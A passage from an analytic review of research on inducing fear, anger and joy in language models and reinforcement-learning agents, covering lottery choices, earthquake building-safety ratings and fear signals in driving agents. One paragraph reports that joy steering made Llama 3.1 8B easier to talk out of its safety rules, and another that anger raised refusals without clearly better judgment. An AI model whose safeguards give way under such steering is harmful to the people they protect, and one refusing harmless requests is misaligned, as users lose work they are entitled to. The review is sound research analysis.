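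In their example, the agent chooses between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. If the model values money at face value, ΔU is 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5. With illustrative values of τ = 1 and b = 0, the probability of gambling is σ(5), or 0.99. If fear lowers b to −6, the probability falls to σ(−1), or 0.27. The agent still responds to payoffs, because increasing the prize to $150 would raise the probability to 0.98. If fear instead reduced τ to nearly zero, the size of the prize would have little effect on the choice.

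The model may not take the payoffs and probabilities at face value, so the full formula allows it to distort both:

ΔU = w(p) × G^ρ − S^ρ

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

G is the prize, S is the sure sum and p is the stated probability. The model treats the prize as having probability w(p), which equals p when α and β are both 1. If fear made the model treat a 10% chance of $100 as a 4% chance, the gamble would be worth $4 to it, less than the sure $5. The exponent ρ is the utility curvature. At ρ = 1, every extra dollar counts equally, and below 1, each counts for less than the one before. At ρ = 0.5, the gamble has a utility of 0.10 × √100 = 1, while the sure $5 has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24.

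Either distortion can produce the same refusals. Suppose a model values a 50% chance of $100 at only $42. It may weigh the probability correctly and have a ρ of 0.8, or it may have a ρ of 1 and treat 50% as 42%. The difference matters because a ρ below 1 is compatible with all four axioms of rational choice, whereas distorted probabilities generally violate independence. Fitted values can also depend heavily on the formula. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same choices by human volunteers and obtained risk exponents of 0.87 and 0.04. Tak and colleagues' curves therefore measure how much the model avoided gambles more reliably than they identify the reason.

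### What Qwen3-4B chose

The sure sums ranged from $10 to $100, the chances of winning from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's expected value from 15% below to 15% above the sure sum. To steer the model, the researchers added emotion vectors to two of its layers. They estimated these vectors from comments that people had labelled by emotion. Other tests covered coin tosses with possible losses, and a choice between an urn with known contents and one with an unknown mix.

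| Test | Neutral | Emotion prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or gamble, fear | Follows expected value closely | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but more often as the payoff rises |
| Sure sum or gamble, anger | Follows expected value closely | Gambles even when the sure sum is worth more | Smaller shift towards gambling |
| Utility curvature ρ, fear | About 1 | Lower, but unstable across wordings | Falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as strength rises |
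| Weight on losses λ, fear | About 1 | Rejects every coin toss | Rises to about 1.5 as strength increases |
| Known or unknown urn, sadness | Strongly prefers the known urn | Prefers it slightly more | Prefers it less, especially at high stakes |

The near-total refusal of gambles under fear prompts is less extreme than it looks, because no gamble was worth more on average than 15% above the sure sum. A person whose utility is the square root of money would also have refused them all. The coin tosses give better evidence. The fear-prompted model refused even the most favourable toss, a $14 win against a $5 loss, which is worth $4.50 on average. That implies a weight on losses above 2.8, compared with common estimates of around 2 for people. When prompted for only mild fear, the model still almost never chose the gamble over a sure sum.

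Steering was easier to adjust than prompting. On a 50% gamble, a ρ of 0.95 means that the expected value must be about 4% higher than the sure sum before the model prefers the gamble, and a ρ of 0.8 means about 19% higher. Against a sure $50, that is about $52 or $59. Both are moderate levels of caution, in the direction usually predicted for fear in people. But very strong steering made the model respond less to payoffs, which suggests that the steering had begun to damage the decision process.

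Steering was also less reliable than prompting across tasks and models. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, another small reasoning model, fear prompts changed utility curvature more clearly than steering did. When models answered without reasoning first, their choices often hardly changed with the payoffs, so shifts caused by emotion were hard to interpret.

Measured by expected value, both emotions made Qwen3-4B worse at choosing between a gamble and a sure sum. It already took the better option nearly every time, so a push in either direction could only lower its expected winnings. If fear makes the model keep a sure $50 instead of taking a gamble with an expected value of $57.50, it gives up $7.50 on average. Emotion could still help a model that starts with a bias, such as avoiding good gambles, but testing that would require an emotion chosen to push against the bias.

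The ambiguity result is less of an improvement than it appears. Steering Qwen3-4B towards sadness made it choose the known urn less often, which matches evidence that sadness can make people less averse to unknown odds. However, the neutral model chose the known urn so often that almost any disturbance could have lowered the rate by making its choices more random. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether sadness mattered, but Tak and colleagues report no such control. The change also had no effect on average winnings, because the prize was the same for both urns and nothing favoured either colour in the unknown urn.

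Consistency fell modestly under both prompting and steering, and fell further as the emotion got stronger. The completeness test repeated each question with the options in a different order. The continuity test raised the chance of a good outcome in steps of five percentage points and checked that the model switched its preference only once. Part of the fall under prompting may come from conflicting instructions, because the continuity and independence questions also told the model to maximise its money. A model also told to act afraid could not always do both. This doesn't explain the errors under steering, which could have been caused by the emotion itself or by general damage from the steering vector.

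### Reasoning about fear and reasoning fearfully

The models' written reasoning suggests that prompting and steering work differently. Tak and colleagues show how Qwen3-8B, a larger version of the model, chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. After a fear prompt, it wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human, reasoned that fear makes people want security, and took the $100. Its tone stayed calm throughout. The model was reasoning about an emotion, much as a novelist might when deciding what a nervous character would do.

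Under fear steering, the same model had no instruction to act afraid, but it wrote that it was shaking and that the user was making it panic. It lost track of whether it was supposed to pick the better or the worse option, copied the instructions several times, and finally took the $100 as well. Here the emotion affected the reasoning itself, but both transcripts end with the same answer, so a study that recorded only the choice would miss the difference. The steered answer may reflect confusion as much as caution, because the researchers steered the model at a strength of 100, the top of the range they recommend for it.

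Much of steering's effect seems to come through the written reasoning. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B only while it reasoned, its choices shifted in broadly the same way as when they steered both the reasoning and the final answer. The hidden activations from the reasoning may still affect the answer, or the fearful text itself may lead the model to a fearful choice. Berg and Kaiser's method of replaying finished text without steering could show how much of the effect comes from the words.

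### Affect or obedience

The size of the prompt effects may therefore have little to do with affect. To produce them, a model only needs to follow the prompt and predict how a frightened person would choose.

One transcript supports this explanation especially well. Qwen3-4B, prompted to show fear, had to say which of two actions was morally better. The first would save one life for certain, and the second had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second saves more lives in either case, so even an extremely risk-averse agent should prefer it. The model worked out that the second would save 3.5 lives on average, wavered, and then chose the first because it had been told to pretend to be afraid. It seems to have followed a rule that frightened people choose certainty, without considering whether there was anything to fear.

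Qwen3-8B made a similar choice under an anger prompt. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, it answered "Indifferent," reasoning that an angry person might no longer care. Under anger steering, it chose the $30. These are single examples, and written reasoning does not always explain the answer. In the neutral version of the same question, for example, the model's reasoning settled on "Indifferent," but its answer was the $30.

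Other experiments have found much smaller effects when emotional text comes without an instruction to act on it. Ho and colleagues placed an angry scene before a card game and found no reliable average effect. Zhao and colleagues put the emotion in the user's first-person words, and making those words more intense had only a modest additional effect. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, emotional stories barely affected decisions under explicit rules, but seven of eight models reversed their decisions when they received a trivial instruction to do so. The tasks and models differ, and questions with a correct answer leave less room for emotion than a choice between gambles. Still, we would expect this pattern if most of the effect came from the instruction rather than the emotional text.

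Obedience to the prompt also explains why milder wording had so little effect. Once a model predicts that a frightened person would take the sure sum, it will take it whether the prompt asks for slight or great fear. An internal state that varied in strength would be more likely to produce a graded response, as steering did.

Asking the model about its emotions can't settle the matter. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick its current emotion from a list, and after an emotion prompt it picked the right one every time, but the prompt had already named the emotion. With one of their steering vectors, 73% of the model's open-ended texts expressed the intended emotion, yet the model named that emotion in under 2% of its answers. So a model can express an emotion in its writing without reporting it, and it can presumably report an emotion it has just seen named without being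 in any unusual state.

A prompted model could still have an affect-like state, because playing a frightened character could activate some of the same internal directions as steering does. A direct test would keep the fear prompt and subtract the fear vector. If gambling returned to normal while the model could still follow other instructions, the prompt would probably be working through that state. Researchers could also tell the model to sound frightened but choose as it normally would, or tell it that frightened people in this study gamble more. A model that is only following instructions should change its choices to suit each prompt.

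Steering doesn't fully avoid this problem, because a fear vector could activate the idea of a frightened person and what the model has read about such people. Tak and colleagues tested models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Sadness and disgust made most of the models reject more unfair offers, as they do in some human studies. Tak and colleagues note that the models may similarly have learned this pattern from their training text, because existing research covers the game and its emotional effects extensively.

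### Why reasoning may increase susceptibility

Tak and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more rational and also more sensitive to induced emotion. The claim about rationality is well supported. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often and followed expected value more closely, which is consistent with Ge and colleagues' results.

The second half is harder to establish. A model whose choices barely respond to payoffs has no stable preference for an emotion to shift, so a systematic effect may show up only once reasoning has made the choices orderly. Reasoning would then be making the effect easier to measure as much as making the model more susceptible to emotion. The best evidence comes from switching reasoning on and off in the same model. When models reasoned before judging legal blame, steering them towards anger tended to make their judgments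 harsher. Without reasoning, the effect could shrink, disappear or reverse, depending on the model.

Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models are less affected than conversational ones by the order of the options or by whether the amounts are gains or losses. This can be reconciled with reasoning models' greater emotional susceptibility. Reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant details, but an instruction to be afraid is relevant to what the user wants, so a model that reasons carefully may work out its implications more thoroughly and apply them more strictly. Reasoning would then increase the instruction's effect without making the model more susceptible to fear.

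Steering involves no such instruction, so its effect needs another explanation. A reasoning model writes hundreds of words before it answers, and each word produced under steering becomes part of the input for the next. A small initial effect could grow as the model reasons, and would have less chance to grow in a model that answers at once. If so, limiting the reasoning's length should reduce the effect of steering. Tak and colleagues suggest varying that length in future work.

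### Side effects outside lotteries

A change in lottery choices may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured the risk preferences of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It used psychological surveys, lotteries and dilemmas written by real people, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas was, but its lottery choices did not. Surveys were also better than lotteries at predicting what kind of advice people preferred. The study did not induce emotions, but it gives reason to doubt that a fear prompt that makes a model choose safer lotteries would also make its career advice more cautious.

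Banayeeanzade and colleagues built their tests around PsySET, a benchmark that checks whether an attempt to induce an emotion works and what else it changes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on safety, truthfulness, fairness and privacy while steering it towards joy or anger. Steering towards either emotion made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a question. This could matter for risk decisions, because a user may describe a risky investment as guaranteed, and a model that accepts the description will underestimate the risk.

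More surprisingly, the joyful model refused fewer forbidden requests, was easier to talk out of its safety rules, and showed more stereotyping and other bias. Prompting the model to be joyful also weakened its safety. This is some evidence that the model wasn't only following instructions, because an instruction to be joyful doesn't ask for help with forbidden requests. But the model might have learned to portray cheerful characters as agreeable, which could also explain the result.

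Anger made the model's language more toxic, as expected, but had little effect on bias. The angry model was also somewhat better at keeping private information from leaking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues think this may be because its answers were shorter and it refused more often. If so, anger made the model more likely to refuse but no better at recognising dangerous requests. Counting the harmless requests it refused would show whether its judgment had improved.

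## Fear steering in building-safety assessment

Fear made Qwen3-4B choose worse between gambles and sure sums because the model already followed expected value closely. But fear might help a model that starts with a fault that fear could offset, such as being too slow to warn. Zhou tested this on photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that takes images as well as text.

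After an earthquake, inspectors mark buildings with coloured tags. In the State of Utah's *ATC-20 Building Classification*, green means safe to occupy, yellow means moderate damage that may need repair before full access, and red means unsafe to occupy. Zhou's test set had 17 green, 11 yellow and 37 red buildings. Without steering, the model gave a red tag to 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and to none of the other 28. Zhou's figures for each colour imply that the model tagged 16 of the remaining 27 unsafe buildings green and 11 yellow.

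The model works in two stages. It first writes a structured description of the building from the photographs, covering the type of construction, the number of storeys and the severity of six hazards, such as collapse, leaning or a loose chimney. A program then retrieves three similar past cases and the relevant inspection rules. The model uses these and its description to assign a probability to each tag, and the most probable tag becomes the rating.

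This set-up imitates SeisMLLM, a published system whose developers trained the description stage for the task. Zhou skipped that training. SeisMLLM picks the right tag 66% of the time and Zhou's version 40%, so some of the problem that steering was meant to correct came from skipping the training.

### A fear direction from unrelated photographs

Zhou took the fear direction from FindingEmo, a collection of photographs of people in varied scenes, which paid volunteers had labelled by emotion. Many frightening photographs show wreckage, so a direction computed from them would partly represent rubble. Adding that direction could well make a model judge buildings unsafe for that reason alone.

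To prevent this, Zhou removed photographs whose labels or search terms mentioned things like earthquakes, war or construction sites. An image model then removed pictures that looked like disasters, and another check removed near-duplicates. This left 1,766 of the 2,457 photographs. The screening removed 45% of the fearful photographs but only 7% of the happy ones, which shows how much the two subjects overlap.

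The fear direction is the model's average activations on 211 fearful photographs minus its average on 211 neutral ones, taken in layers 22 to 24 of 28. To choose the steering strength, Zhou added different multiples of this difference and asked the model to name the emotion in other photographs. The model became much worse at this with the full difference or twice that, but not with half, so Zhou fixed the strength at 0.5 before testing the model on any buildings.

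Even at that strength, the direction's effect on the emotion task varied between sets of photographs. It raised the share the model labeled fearful by about 8 percentage points in one set and 46 in another of the same size. Zhou does not explain the difference.

### Readier to warn

With fear added in both stages, the model gave red tags to 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings and to 10 of the other 28. To split this change into discrimination and criterion, Zhou needed a correction, because the z of a false-alarm rate of zero is infinite. The correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total:

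H = (hits + 0.5) / (unsafe buildings + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (other buildings + 1)

Before steering, H is 10.5/38 = 0.276 and F is 0.5/29 = 0.017, so z(H) = −0.594 and z(F) = −2.114. Then:

d′ = −0.594 + 2.114 = 1.52

c = −½(−0.594 − 2.114) = +1.35

After steering, H is 28.5/38 = 0.750 and F is 10.5/29 = 0.362, so z(H) = 0.674 and z(F) = −0.353. Then:

d′ = 0.674 + 0.353 = 1.03

c = −½(0.674 − 0.353) = −0.16

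The criterion fell by 1.5, and discrimination did not improve. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* found the reverse in humans. The threat of a shock raised discrimination (d′) and left the criterion roughly unchanged.

The table gives the same figures for Zhou's other conditions. Some of the counts are worked back from the rates that Zhou reports.

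| Condition | Unsafe buildings tagged red (of 37) | Others tagged red (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |
| 256 "fear neurons" amplified | 11 | 1 | 1.11 | +1.07 |
| Fear added while describing only | 27 | 9 | 1.04 | −0.07 |
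| Fear added while rating only | 11 | 0 | 1.60 | +1.32 |
| No steering, lower output threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| No steering, dataset's own descriptions | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | +0.91 |

Subtracting fear removed every red tag. The d′ of −0.11 in that row is an artefact of the correction, since we can't measure how well a model distinguishes safe from unsafe buildings if it never labels any unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same length produced two more hits and two false alarms, and adding a happiness direction produced one more hit. Neither change in hits was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in hit rate from adding fear is 31 to 67 percentage points.

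Zhou tried only one random direction at this strength. Five more random directions at double the strength each caught at most four extra unsafe buildings, while fear at that strength caught 23. Five directions are too few for a significant result, but the gap is large.

Zhou identified the "fear neurons" by looking for individual units that responded strongly to fearful photographs. Switching them off made the model worse at recognising fear but hardly affected its recognition of other emotions. Neither switching them off nor amplifying them had much effect on the building ratings, so the units a model needs to recognise fear in a picture are not necessarily the ones that change its decisions.

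### Changed descriptions

Steering only while the model wrote its descriptions caught 17 more unsafe buildings, or 94% of the full effect. When Zhou instead added fear only while the model chose a tag, leaving the unsteered descriptions, retrieved cases and rules unchanged, the model caught one more unsafe building.

Fear seems to have worked by changing the written evidence, since it barely changed the rating when that evidence stayed the same. This is closer to overestimating the danger than to needing less damage before warning, even though a lower criterion suggests the second. Steering the stages separately was valuable because hits and false alarms alone could not have shown this.

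The severity of the damage the model described does not by itself explain its ratings. Adding fear raised the average summed severity of the six hazards from 5.0 to 6.6, but subtracting fear raised it almost as much, from 5.3 to 6.6, while the red tags disappeared. Agreement on the type of construction, which has nothing to do with danger, fell to 27 of the 65 buildings. The steering changed the descriptions in many ways, and nobody has yet identified which of these changed the ratings.

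An engineer can get more warnings by lowering a threshold, which leaves the description of each building unchanged. Adding fear also produces more warnings, but it alters the descriptions, which may then misstate what a building is made of.

### What the extra warnings cost

Fear steering caught 18 more unsafe buildings and wrongly flagged 10 more safe ones. It therefore reduces the expected harm if missing an unsafe building is more than about 0.56 (10/18) times as harmful as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would rate a miss below that, so steering clearly reduces the expected harm on this test set.

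Fear steering caught 19 unsafe buildings that the unsteered model had missed, but it missed one that the unsteered model had correctly tagged red. That building must have turned green ("safe to occupy") under fear, because otherwise Zhou's totals don't match the reported number of ratings that moved between each pair of colours toward greater severity.

The trade-off also depends on how common unsafe buildings are. They make up 57% of Zhou's test set. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, over 93,000 buildings in the city of Los Angeles needed inspection, and nearly 2,000 of them (about 2%) were red-tagged as unsafe (California Seismic Safety Commission, 2020). At Zhou's rates, steering would have caught about 970 more of those 2,000 buildings and wrongly flagged about 32,500 more of the buildings without red tags. Steering would then be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 33 times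 as harmful as a false alarm.

A miss could well be that harmful, because people can die in an unsafe building. A false alarm also need not be final. The Applied Technology Council, which publishes the tagging guidelines, stresses that a red tag does not automatically mean condemnation or demolition. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, since 11 of Zhou's 28 comparison buildings had yellow-tag damage, a much larger share than in Los Angeles. Still, 32,500 needless closures would empty a third of the inspected buildings and overwhelm the engineers who have to recheck them. The test set can't show whether this amount of fear would be right for a real city.

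Better descriptions would be a remedy with fewer false alarms. When Zhou replaced the model's descriptions with the ones published in the dataset, the unsteered model caught 23 unsafe buildings with no false alarms. Fear steering caught five more but raised 10 false alarms, so it is preferable only if a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm.

The published descriptions alone recovered 13 of the 27 misses, so much of the model's apparent reluctance to warn was due to poor description. These descriptions are presumably better than any a model would write today, so 13 is an upper estimate. Zhou argues that better recognition would not have fixed the problem, because the criterion stayed high at +0.91 even with the published descriptions. This is partly right, since the model still missed 14 unsafe buildings while raising no false alarms.

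### Compared with lowering the threshold

An alternative to steering is to leave the model unchanged and give a red tag whenever its probability of "unsafe" exceeds a lower threshold. Zhou lowered the threshold until the unsteered model also issued 38 red tags. Its d′ was then 0.53, compared with 1.03 for the steered model. Zhou concludes that lowering the threshold reduces discrimination far more than steering does, and calls this the practical case for steering.

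Lowering a threshold does not change the model's evidence, so it cannot make the model worse at telling buildings apart. Yet d′, the measure of that ability, fell from 1.52 to 0.53, which is a problem for the conclusion. The likely cause is the formula's assumption of bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, z(H) and z(F) rise by the same amount when the threshold drops, but here z(H) rose by 1.04 and z(F) by 2.03, a ratio of 0.51.

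Ratios below 1 may be common in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well three models' confidence separated right from wrong answers to factual questions, and found ratios between 0.52 and 0.84. When the widths are unequal, moving the threshold alone changes d′.

The small counts make this worse. The unsteered model's d′ depends heavily on its having raised no false alarms. Amplifying the fear neurons added one hit and one false alarm, which lowered d′ to 1.11.

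So the fall from 1.52 to 1.03 under fear steering is poor evidence that fear harmed discrimination. The ratio for that change is 0.72, well within Cacioli's range, so a shift in criterion alone could have produced the whole fall. It is fairer to compare the models at equal numbers of warnings, where the steered model performs better.

But steering comes out ahead by very little. The d′ of 0.53 corresponds to 25 hits and 13 false alarms, compared with 28 and 10 for steering. Steering therefore caught three more unsafe buildings and raised three fewer false alarms. Zhou does not test whether this difference could be due to chance. If the two methods disagreed about only those six buildings, an exact paired test would give p = 0.03. If they also disagreed about two more, with each method right about one, p would be 0.07. They probably disagreed about more than that, because steering rewrote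 the descriptions so thoroughly.

In the threshold sweep, the 10 buildings that the unsteered model rated most likely to be unsafe were all unsafe. Of the next 28, 15 were unsafe, about one more than picking 28 at random from the remaining 55 would have found. Beyond the top 10, the model's probabilities therefore contained almost no information about which buildings were dangerous. This fits poorly with Zhou's diagnosis that the model perceives the damage but is reluctant to act on it. Thresholding also looks bad here for a reason specific to this system, since a threshold can't separate safe from unsafe buildings when the probabilities barely distinguish them.

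A larger study suggests that simple adjustments can match steering. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered five language models towards acting, using a direction taken from the models' yes and no answers rather than from an emotion. They tested the models on five sets of questions about, for example, whether to call a tool or ask for more information. Steering worked well when they chose its direction and strength from 50 labelled examples. Adding a constant to the model's score for one answer word, which amounts to moving the output threshold, worked as well in 19 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

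Zhou's result could still be a real exception. Dong and colleagues steered models that mostly gave short answers, while Zhou's steering acted on long descriptions of photographs, and a rewritten description can contain information that the original lacked. Zhou could test this by also sweeping the threshold on the steered model and comparing the two full curves on several hundred buildings. Zhou also did not compare steering with telling the model in the prompt how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The prompt clearly affects the model's decisions, because the model issued no red tags when the prompt lacked two worked examples.

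A threshold can also be adjusted more precisely than fear steering. An engineer can set it to produce any number of warnings and match it to a stated cost, whereas only one of the three positive fear strengths that Zhou tried left the model usable.

### Fear, negative valence and other models

Zhou planned to steer with sadness to test whether any unpleasant emotion would have the same effect as fear. The comparison was impossible because every positive sadness strength Zhou tried made the model call nearly all photographs sad. The happiness result shows that not every emotion has the same effect as fear, but the effect may come from negative valence in general. High arousal doesn't easily explain the effect, because the volunteers had rated the fearful photographs as slightly less arousing than the sad ones. Steering with disgust, or with a general unpleasantness vector like Berg and Kaiser's,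 would help settle whether negative valence is responsible.

The gain in overall accuracy is also uncertain. Zhou measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the three colours, and found that fear steering raised it by 0.17 (p = 0.034). Only one of Zhou's 24 such comparisons remained significant after correction for their number. That comparison must have had a p-value of about 0.002 or lower, so it was not the gain from fear steering. Much of the gain also came simply from assigning more red tags, since most of the test buildings are unsafe. The improvement in accuracy is therefore not well established, unlike the rise in red tags for these 65 buildings and this one model.

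Other models may need steering in the opposite direction. Zhou cites a study in which Claude 3 Opus found only 29% of the hazards at construction sites. *Decoding the Disaster* (Yin, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on rating the severity of damage in photographs that the public had taken after disasters. It compared their ratings with reference ratings by Google's Gemini, a sample of which two experts had checked.

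| Model | Rated damage too high | Rated damage too low |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.3% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.6% | 15.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.0% | 4.1% |

Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger relative of Zhou's model, tends to overstate damage. Adding fear to it or to InternVL3-8B would probably make the ratings worse. Dong and colleagues also found that the effect of steering depends on which way a model already leans. They pushed all five of their models towards acting, without first checking each model's existing bias, and accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations.

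## Warning signals learned from past outcomes

Zhou's fear vector came from photographs unrelated to the buildings the model was judging. A somatic marker, by contrast, reflects how similar past choices turned out. Engineers have been building signals closer to somatic markers in reinforcement learning for about a decade, and one recent experiment tried such a signal in a language model.

### Subtracting fear from the value of an action

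In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation and then acts well. This estimate is the action's Q value. After every step, the agent moves its estimate towards a target, the reward it just received plus the highest Q value available in the new situation. A deep Q-network (DQN) makes these estimates with a neural network.

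Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that a DQN can keep repeating a disastrous mistake. Once the agent learns to avoid a disaster, it stops collecting new examples of it, and the old ones drop out of its store of recent experience. Further training then overwrites what it learned, until it makes the mistake again. A large penalty for failing doesn't solve this, because the agent forgets the penalty too.

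Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which keeps its examples of danger permanently. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program files the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of steps it counts back is called the fear radius. From these files, the fear model learns to output a number F, between 0 and 1, for how likely a situation is to lead to catastrophe soon. The agent then learns from a reduced target:

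target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ are the actions available there, and λ is the strength of the fear. Suppose a step towards a cliff brings a reward of 0.9 and a future value of 10, while a step back brings 0.8 and 9.5. Without fear, the targets are 10.9 and 10.3, so the agent steps forward. If λ is 40 and F is 0.3 near the edge but 0.01 further back, the targets become −1.1 and 9.9, so the agent steps back.

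Lipton and colleagues tested a similar problem, a hill on which reward rises with height until the player falls off the top. Ordinary DQNs kept dying, while all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also raised the score in three Atari games. Agents with it lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before. A fear signal can therefore increase reward without making an agent safer, perhaps because the agent can score more by sacrificing lives.

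A warning also has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. When an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, the fear model sometimes signaled danger only in the last five moves before a fall, too late to prevent it. In more successful runs, the model often gave intermediate values of 0.1 to 0.5, so Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 20 steps for this task.

Fear can make an agent give up reward it could have earned safely, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. With the λ of 40 used on the hill, the same ε allows a loss of 0.8, which is most of the available reward. The guarantee would be weak for a rescue robot, whose best policy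 often takes it close to danger.

F also overstates the danger if read as a probability, because the fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, however rare danger is. If only one situation in 100 is dangerous, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true chance of about 1%. A smaller λ can compensate for this.

### Signals borrowed from human drivers

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, took the warning signal from people. Four drivers steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each while a finger sensor recorded their pulse. When a person is startled or anxious, blood leaves the fingers and the pulse wave there shrinks. In one recording, it began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. A neural network learned to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest). The agent, a DQN, then learned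 from a mixed reward:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

The task reward is r and the predicted pulse is r̃, so a lower λ in this formula gives the warning signal more influence. Suppose driving fast on an open stretch has r = 1 and r̃ = 0.8, while standing still has r = 0 and r̃ = 0.9. At λ = 0.25, the combined reward is 0.85 for driving and 0.675 for standing still. At λ = 0, it is higher for standing still, at 0.9 compared with 0.8 for driving.

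Across three tasks (keeping up speed, travelling far and reaching a goal), agents learned faster when the pulse signal was mixed into the task reward than from the task reward alone. Intermediate values of λ, such as 0.25, worked best. Agents with a very low λ stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor also faded the signal out by setting λ to 1 − 1/N on the Nth attempt, so that the pulse made up the whole reward on the first attempt, half of it on the second and 1% on the hundredth. This gave longer drives without a collision than a fixed λ of 0.25, which suggests that caution helps most while an agent knows little.

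The pulse signal might only have measured how close the walls were. McDuff and Kapoor tested this by replacing it with a bonus for distance from the wall, which performed worse. But they tried only one distance formula, and it didn't include speed or turning. Training the network on pulse recordings matched with the wrong video frames would show more directly whether the drivers' reactions mattered.

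r̃ is based on the drivers' reactions, not the agent's own crashes. The agent therefore has a warning before its first accident, but it cannot correct that warning from its own experience. If the drivers had been nervous about a harmless ramp, the penalty would remain however often the agent crossed the ramp safely.

Two later papers use human brain signals. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning with signals linked to noticing an error than with a reward that came only rarely. This held for data from nearly all of the 12 participants. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator and trained a network to predict from the scene when a driver's brain would respond strongly to a sudden change.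 Subtracting this prediction from the reward improved collision avoidance. This brain response reflects surprise and difficulty, so it is less specific to danger than fear would be.

### Fear of unfamiliar situations

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define fear as a mixture of predicted harm and uncertainty:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

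Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the uncertainty of the agent's predictions, and β sets the balance between them. With β = 0.5, an unfamiliar junction with a 10% chance of a violation and an uncertainty of 0.7 has a fear value of 0.4. A familiar one with a 50% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a fear value of 0.3. This agent therefore avoids ambiguity as well as risk, and it can assign a higher fear value to the junction where a violation is less likely.

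During training, an expert takes over whenever fear exceeds a threshold, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. Hu and colleagues found that too much fear makes driving overly conservative, so their threshold falls when the agent's recent predictions have been wrong and rises when they have been accurate. They tested the method, called SAGE, on 100 scenarios from recorded traffic, both in their ordinary form and with the other cars made more dangerous.

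| Method | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic | Average speed, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no fear signal) | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| FNI-RL (earlier fear method) | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

SAGE drove only about 5% slower than SAC, so it did not avoid collisions just by driving slowly. But SAGE also learned from an expert, another trained driving program, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of this training from the benefit of fear. Among other designs of this kind, *Brain-SAD* (2026) uses a changing fear cost to adjust a driving agent's choice of action.

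### One marker for each situation

Lima and Martinho (2026), in *Biomimetic Synthetic Somatic Markers in the Pixelverse*, reduced the somatic marker to a single stored number. Their world is a 3 × 3 grid in which each cell has a 30% chance of switching on or off at every step. The agent sees only how many cells are on in each row. Each such pattern has a marker V, which starts at 0 and changes after each outcome:

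V ← V + 0.1 × outcome, kept between −1 and 1

The outcome is +1 if the next grid has at most three cells on, and −1 otherwise. When V is below −0.5, the agent replaces the grid with a new random one.

Lima and Martinho write that the marker agent spent more time in good states than the agents they compared it with, but their table lists 24% for both the marker agent and an agent that reset the grid at random. Leaving the grid alone would do about as well, because 130 of the 512 possible grids have at most three cells on, and random switching produces all 512 equally often. The marker agent averaged only 1.7 resets in 100 steps, but this doesn't show skill, because a marker needs six more bad outcomes than good ones to cross the threshold, and even the most common patterns appear only about five times in 100 steps.

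The design also makes avoidance permanent, so the agent could never learn that a situation had become harmless. Resetting counts as a bad outcome for the pattern that prompted it. Once a marker has dropped below −0.5, each new encounter therefore lowers it further or leaves it at the minimum.

### Replaying an emotion in a language model

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, recorded a language model's emotional state during one experience and restored it during a similar one. The model was Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has one billion parameters and is very small by current standards.

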